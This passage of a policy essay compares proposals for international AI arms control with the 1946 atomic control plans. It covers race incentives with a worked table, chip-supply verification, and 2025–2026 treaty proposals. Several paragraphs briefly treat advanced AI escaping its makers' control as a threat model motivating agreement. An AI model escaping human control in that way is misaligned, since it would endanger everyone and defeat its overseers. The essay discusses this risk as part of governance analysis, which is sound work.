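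Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest a different deadline for agreement. A state that does not know whether it will win a race has reason to want strict limits, because it may lose. As it grows more confident of winning, it will want weaker limits, or limits that apply mainly to others. On this account, governments should agree before they know who is ahead, which could be well before the capability spreads or even exists. By June 1946 everyone knew that the United States was ahead. The time to agree on limits for the bomb was closer to July 1944, when Bohr wrote to Roosevelt, though the United States was well ahead even then.

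#### Whether a state that is behind would sign

The Soviet Union did not sign in 1946, but most countries without nuclear weapons later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that these countries relied on major powers for protection and got help with nuclear energy in return for accepting limits. A state in that position might accept a similar bargain on AI, but China, the country that American proposals most need to include, does not depend on the United States for protection.

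Emery-Xu and colleagues searched arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The ban on biological weapons does not qualify, because the countries that gave them up in the 1970s had nuclear weapons, which were more useful, and the treaty had no inspections. A 1967 treaty kept nuclear weapons out of orbit when few people thought they would be much use there. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences once such defences began to look practical.

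This is good evidence that an AI treaty between major powers would be unprecedented, but weaker evidence that one is impossible. The test is easy to fail because when a major power gives up a weapon, a historian can usually find another weapon that did a similar job, or a general who thought the abandoned one was not worth having.

Whether a state prefers an agreement to a race for advanced AI depends on both the terms of the agreement and the state's fear of the technology. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 points to a state, and that losing it or suffering a disaster that ruins everyone is worth nothing. If w is the state's chance of winning and p is the chance that the race ends in disaster, racing is worth 100w(1 − p) points. The state will prefer an agreement worth A points once p is greater than 1 − A/(100w).

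| State | Terms of the agreement | Value of the agreement | Value of racing if there is no risk | Risk of disaster above which the state prefers to sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, with a 90% chance of winning | Equal | 40 | 90 | 56% |
| Leader, with a 90% chance of winning | Preserve the lead | 70 | 90 | 22% |
| State behind, with a 10% chance of winning | Equal | 40 | 10 | Signs at any risk |
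| State behind, with a 10% chance of winning | Preserve the lead | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Either of two equal rivals | Equal | 40 | 50 | 20% |

Suppose both governments put the risk at 30 per cent. The leading state will sign an agreement that preserves its lead but refuse one with equal terms. The state that is behind will do the opposite. Two equal rivals that saw the same risk would both accept equal terms.

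The two unequal states could still agree to a compromise. At a risk of 30 per cent, the leader needs an agreement worth at least 63 points and the other state needs one worth at least 7, so terms worth 65 to the leader and 10 to the other state would suit both. The example leaves out cheating, which would make every agreement worth less. It does suggest that states can agree even when one is behind, provided that the leader offers the other something better than permanent second place. Baruch and Gromyko never looked for such terms, because neither negotiated over a timetable.

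The third premise is therefore true of some states and some terms. It is probably false for a major rival if the agreement simply freezes the leader's advantage, as Boudreaux also concludes.

### How AI differs from atomic weapons

Several of the differences scholars list are fairly simple. The table draws mainly on Zaidi and Dafoe, who wrote before the recent growth in AI.

| Subject | Atomic weapons in the 1940s | AI |
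|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mainly private companies |
| Knowledge | Basic science widely known, engineering secret | Much more of it public and international |
| Civilian use | Hardly any, and of uncertain value | Already widespread and valuable |
| Danger | Obvious after Hiroshima | Harder to see, and partly theoretical |
| Accidents | Relatively easy to manage | Harder, because the system itself adapts |
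| Verification | Tests and materials leave physical traces | Harder for outsiders to check |
| Value of getting further ahead | Levels off once a country can retaliate | No obvious limit |

Private companies now do much of the work that governments did in the 1940s. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) reports that companies released all but three of the dozens of important AI models that Stanford University tracked in 2022. In 2021 the American government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its AI laboratory DeepMind alone. Truman could order the Manhattan Project to stop making bombs, but a president who wanted to stop AI development today would need legal power over several large companies. Chesterman finds that most governments outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing business or falling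 behind.

Private ownership could help in one respect, because companies have to obey the law in every country where they do business. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even countries with little technology of their own can impose billion-dollar fines. No country could use fines this way against the Soviet Union. But governments may take closer control of AI if they come to see it as vital to their security, and this advantage would then disappear.

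For any scheme like the ADA, the most important difference between AI and atomic weapons is probably that a trained model can be copied. Even with Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb, the Soviet Union needed years to make the plutonium. Someone who steals a trained model has the product itself. Running it takes far less computing power than training it did, and Emery-Xu and colleagues put the cost at as little as a few cents per use. The consultants of 1946 could rely on the long process of turning knowledge into a weapon, but a thief who takes a model can skip most of that process.

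AI's civilian uses create a problem for international ownership that atomic energy did not yet pose in 1946. The ADA could have taken over the world's reactors before anyone depended on them for electricity. An international owner of AI would take over something that businesses and ordinary people already use every day, and they would notice if it worked badly.

Inspection could also do more damage than it does with atomic bombs, which work just as well after being counted. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that software for attacking computers works mainly because the target does not know about it, so an inspector who lists it may make it useless. The conflict between openness and security that hampered inspection in 1946 would be worse for such software, since a single leak could ruin the weapon as well as reveal its location.

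Scholars often add that AI has had no Hiroshima. Several works in Hatz's review contrast today's disagreement about the risks of AI with a united reaction to the bombing of 1945, but the reaction was more divided than that. Hiroshima helped persuade American officials to propose international control, and two weeks later Stalin put Beria in charge of a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. A disaster that showed everyone what AI could do might both increase support for a treaty and start a race.

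Agreement could be easier for AI than it was for the bomb if advanced AI may escape its makers' control. The leading country would then be in danger too, and would have a reason to stop, which Truman did not have, because the American stockpile endangered other countries but was unlikely to harm Americans. In the numerical example, this danger is the risk p, which for the bomb was close to zero in the short term. The risk makes agreement easier only if governments believe in it, and nothing has demonstrated the loss of control that some researchers fear as convincingly as nuclear explosions demonstrated the power of the bomb.

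Zaidi and Dafoe also thought in 2021 that the great powers' interests were less incompatible than those of the superpowers in the 1940s, and that they knew more about each other than the superpowers had. That judgement has become harder to accept. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) regard American and Chinese aims as fundamentally at odds. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, was written for the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American research group.

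### Counting chips instead of uranium

People who want an AI agreement answer the problem of copying by pointing to the computer chips used to train AI. Software may be impossible to count, but the chips are physical objects, and the most advanced ones are difficult to make. Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments could control these chips for much the same reason that they control uranium. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) argues that nuclear-style control suits AI if the technology is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that can be monitored.

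The supply chain for advanced chips is narrower than the uranium supply ever was. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the most advanced chips require machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines. An agreement could begin there. An international register might record each advanced chip when it leaves the factory and track it to a data centre. Inspectors would then look for chips missing from the register and for large undeclared groups of chips. Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear verification in 2023, thought this approach could make verification about as manageable as some problems that arms control inspectors had already solved, if governments developed the methods in time.

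Counting chips has several limits:

- Chips give off no radiation, so a hidden data centre is harder to detect than hidden nuclear material, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge.
- A count shows how much computing power a country has, but not what it is doing with it. The same chips might be training a dangerous system or serving ordinary customers.
- If training to a given level really becomes ten times cheaper every two years, a limit on chips that works today will allow much more capable systems later, and inspectors will have to watch ever smaller data centres.
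- A model that someone has already trained and released needs relatively few chips to run.
- A country may learn to make advanced chips for itself.

Groves's effort to buy up the richest uranium ore slowed the Soviet bomb but did not stop it. Control of AI chips may likewise gain time without lasting indefinitely.

It also matters whether a country uses its control of supplies to reach an agreement or to beat its rivals. American, Japanese and Dutch export controls already prevent China from buying some advanced chips and the equipment to make them, according to Ho and colleagues. These controls are closer to what Groves did than to what Baruch proposed. They could give the United States something to offer in a negotiation, but they also give China a reason to build its own supply and to suspect that any American plan for registering chips is meant to keep it behind. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips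 for Peace", a 2024 proposal named after Eisenhower's speech, tries to combine the two uses. Members would regulate advanced AI at home and share its benefits widely, while restricting supplies to countries that stayed out. That could appeal to a small country that wants access to AI, but a rival large enough to make its own chips might see the offer as an ultimatum.

Vermeer's conditions also suggest a better version of the window argument. Controlling physical supplies is practical while advanced AI remains expensive and depends on equipment that few companies can make. The window for such an agreement would close when those conditions changed, even if the number of leading countries stayed the same.

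### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement to halt dangerous advances in AI until development can continue without risking human extinction, international instability or misuse. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about AI that nobody can control. The draft assumes that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely result is catastrophe (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026).

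On that assumption, superintelligence is dangerous even if only one party has it, so preventing its spread would not be enough. The closest nuclear parallel is then the 1952 proposal to ban hydrogen bomb tests before anyone had carried one out. A ban agreed before anyone has superintelligence would not require anyone to give it up first. But Nitze's objection to the test ban, that a rival might catch up and then break its promise, also applies to AI, and is harder to answer there because training an AI system is much easier to hide than exploding a hydrogen bomb.

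AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by six researchers and forecasters, describes a different approach. The United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, about a year before AI would otherwise have taken over AI research completely, and put off superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and all of them then advance slowly together. The two countries also enter an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction", which depends on each being able to destroy the other's computing power. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed a related form of deterrence in 2025, in which each power could sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI.

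This plan reverses the window argument's second premise. It calls for more companies to reach the frontier, on the grounds that secrecy and the hope of winning make the race dangerous. It is much closer to the general openness Bohr wanted than to Baruch's plan, which put controls before most disclosures.

Total openness answers the complaint that a treaty would lock in the American lead, since the lead would disappear. But the United States would have to give up more. Senators resisted even limited disclosures about atomic energy in 1945, and this plan would have American companies publish the research that keeps them ahead. Unlike a halt in production, publication cannot be undone if the agreement collapses. AI Futures Project says the scenario is a recommendation, not its best guess about the future. It expects companies to build AI smarter than people within one to ten years, and does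 not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead or to slow down by itself.

Other writers think the nuclear model is misleading. The Department of Defense researchers and other specialists who discuss these questions do not all oppose cooperation.

The AI Frontiers guest article, which says its views are not the department's, objects that a nuclear framework raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular uses of AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers traditional arms control badly suited to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities. It proposes new arrangements instead, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. The consultants of 1946 faced a similar problem in separating safe atomic activities from dangerous ones.

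Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control altogether. They argue that a country will need its own advanced AI to remain a great power, for economic and military reasons, and they distrust the international regulation that China has proposed. If they are right about what great powers need, neither the leader nor its main rival has much reason to sign a treaty. Their case is strongest against a treaty that nobody can verify, and weaker if the leading country might lose control of its own AI, because its lead would then protect it less than they suppose. MIRI thinks this danger outweighs the danger from a rival. Arguments from 1946 cannot settle that disagreement, because the question did not arise with the bomb.
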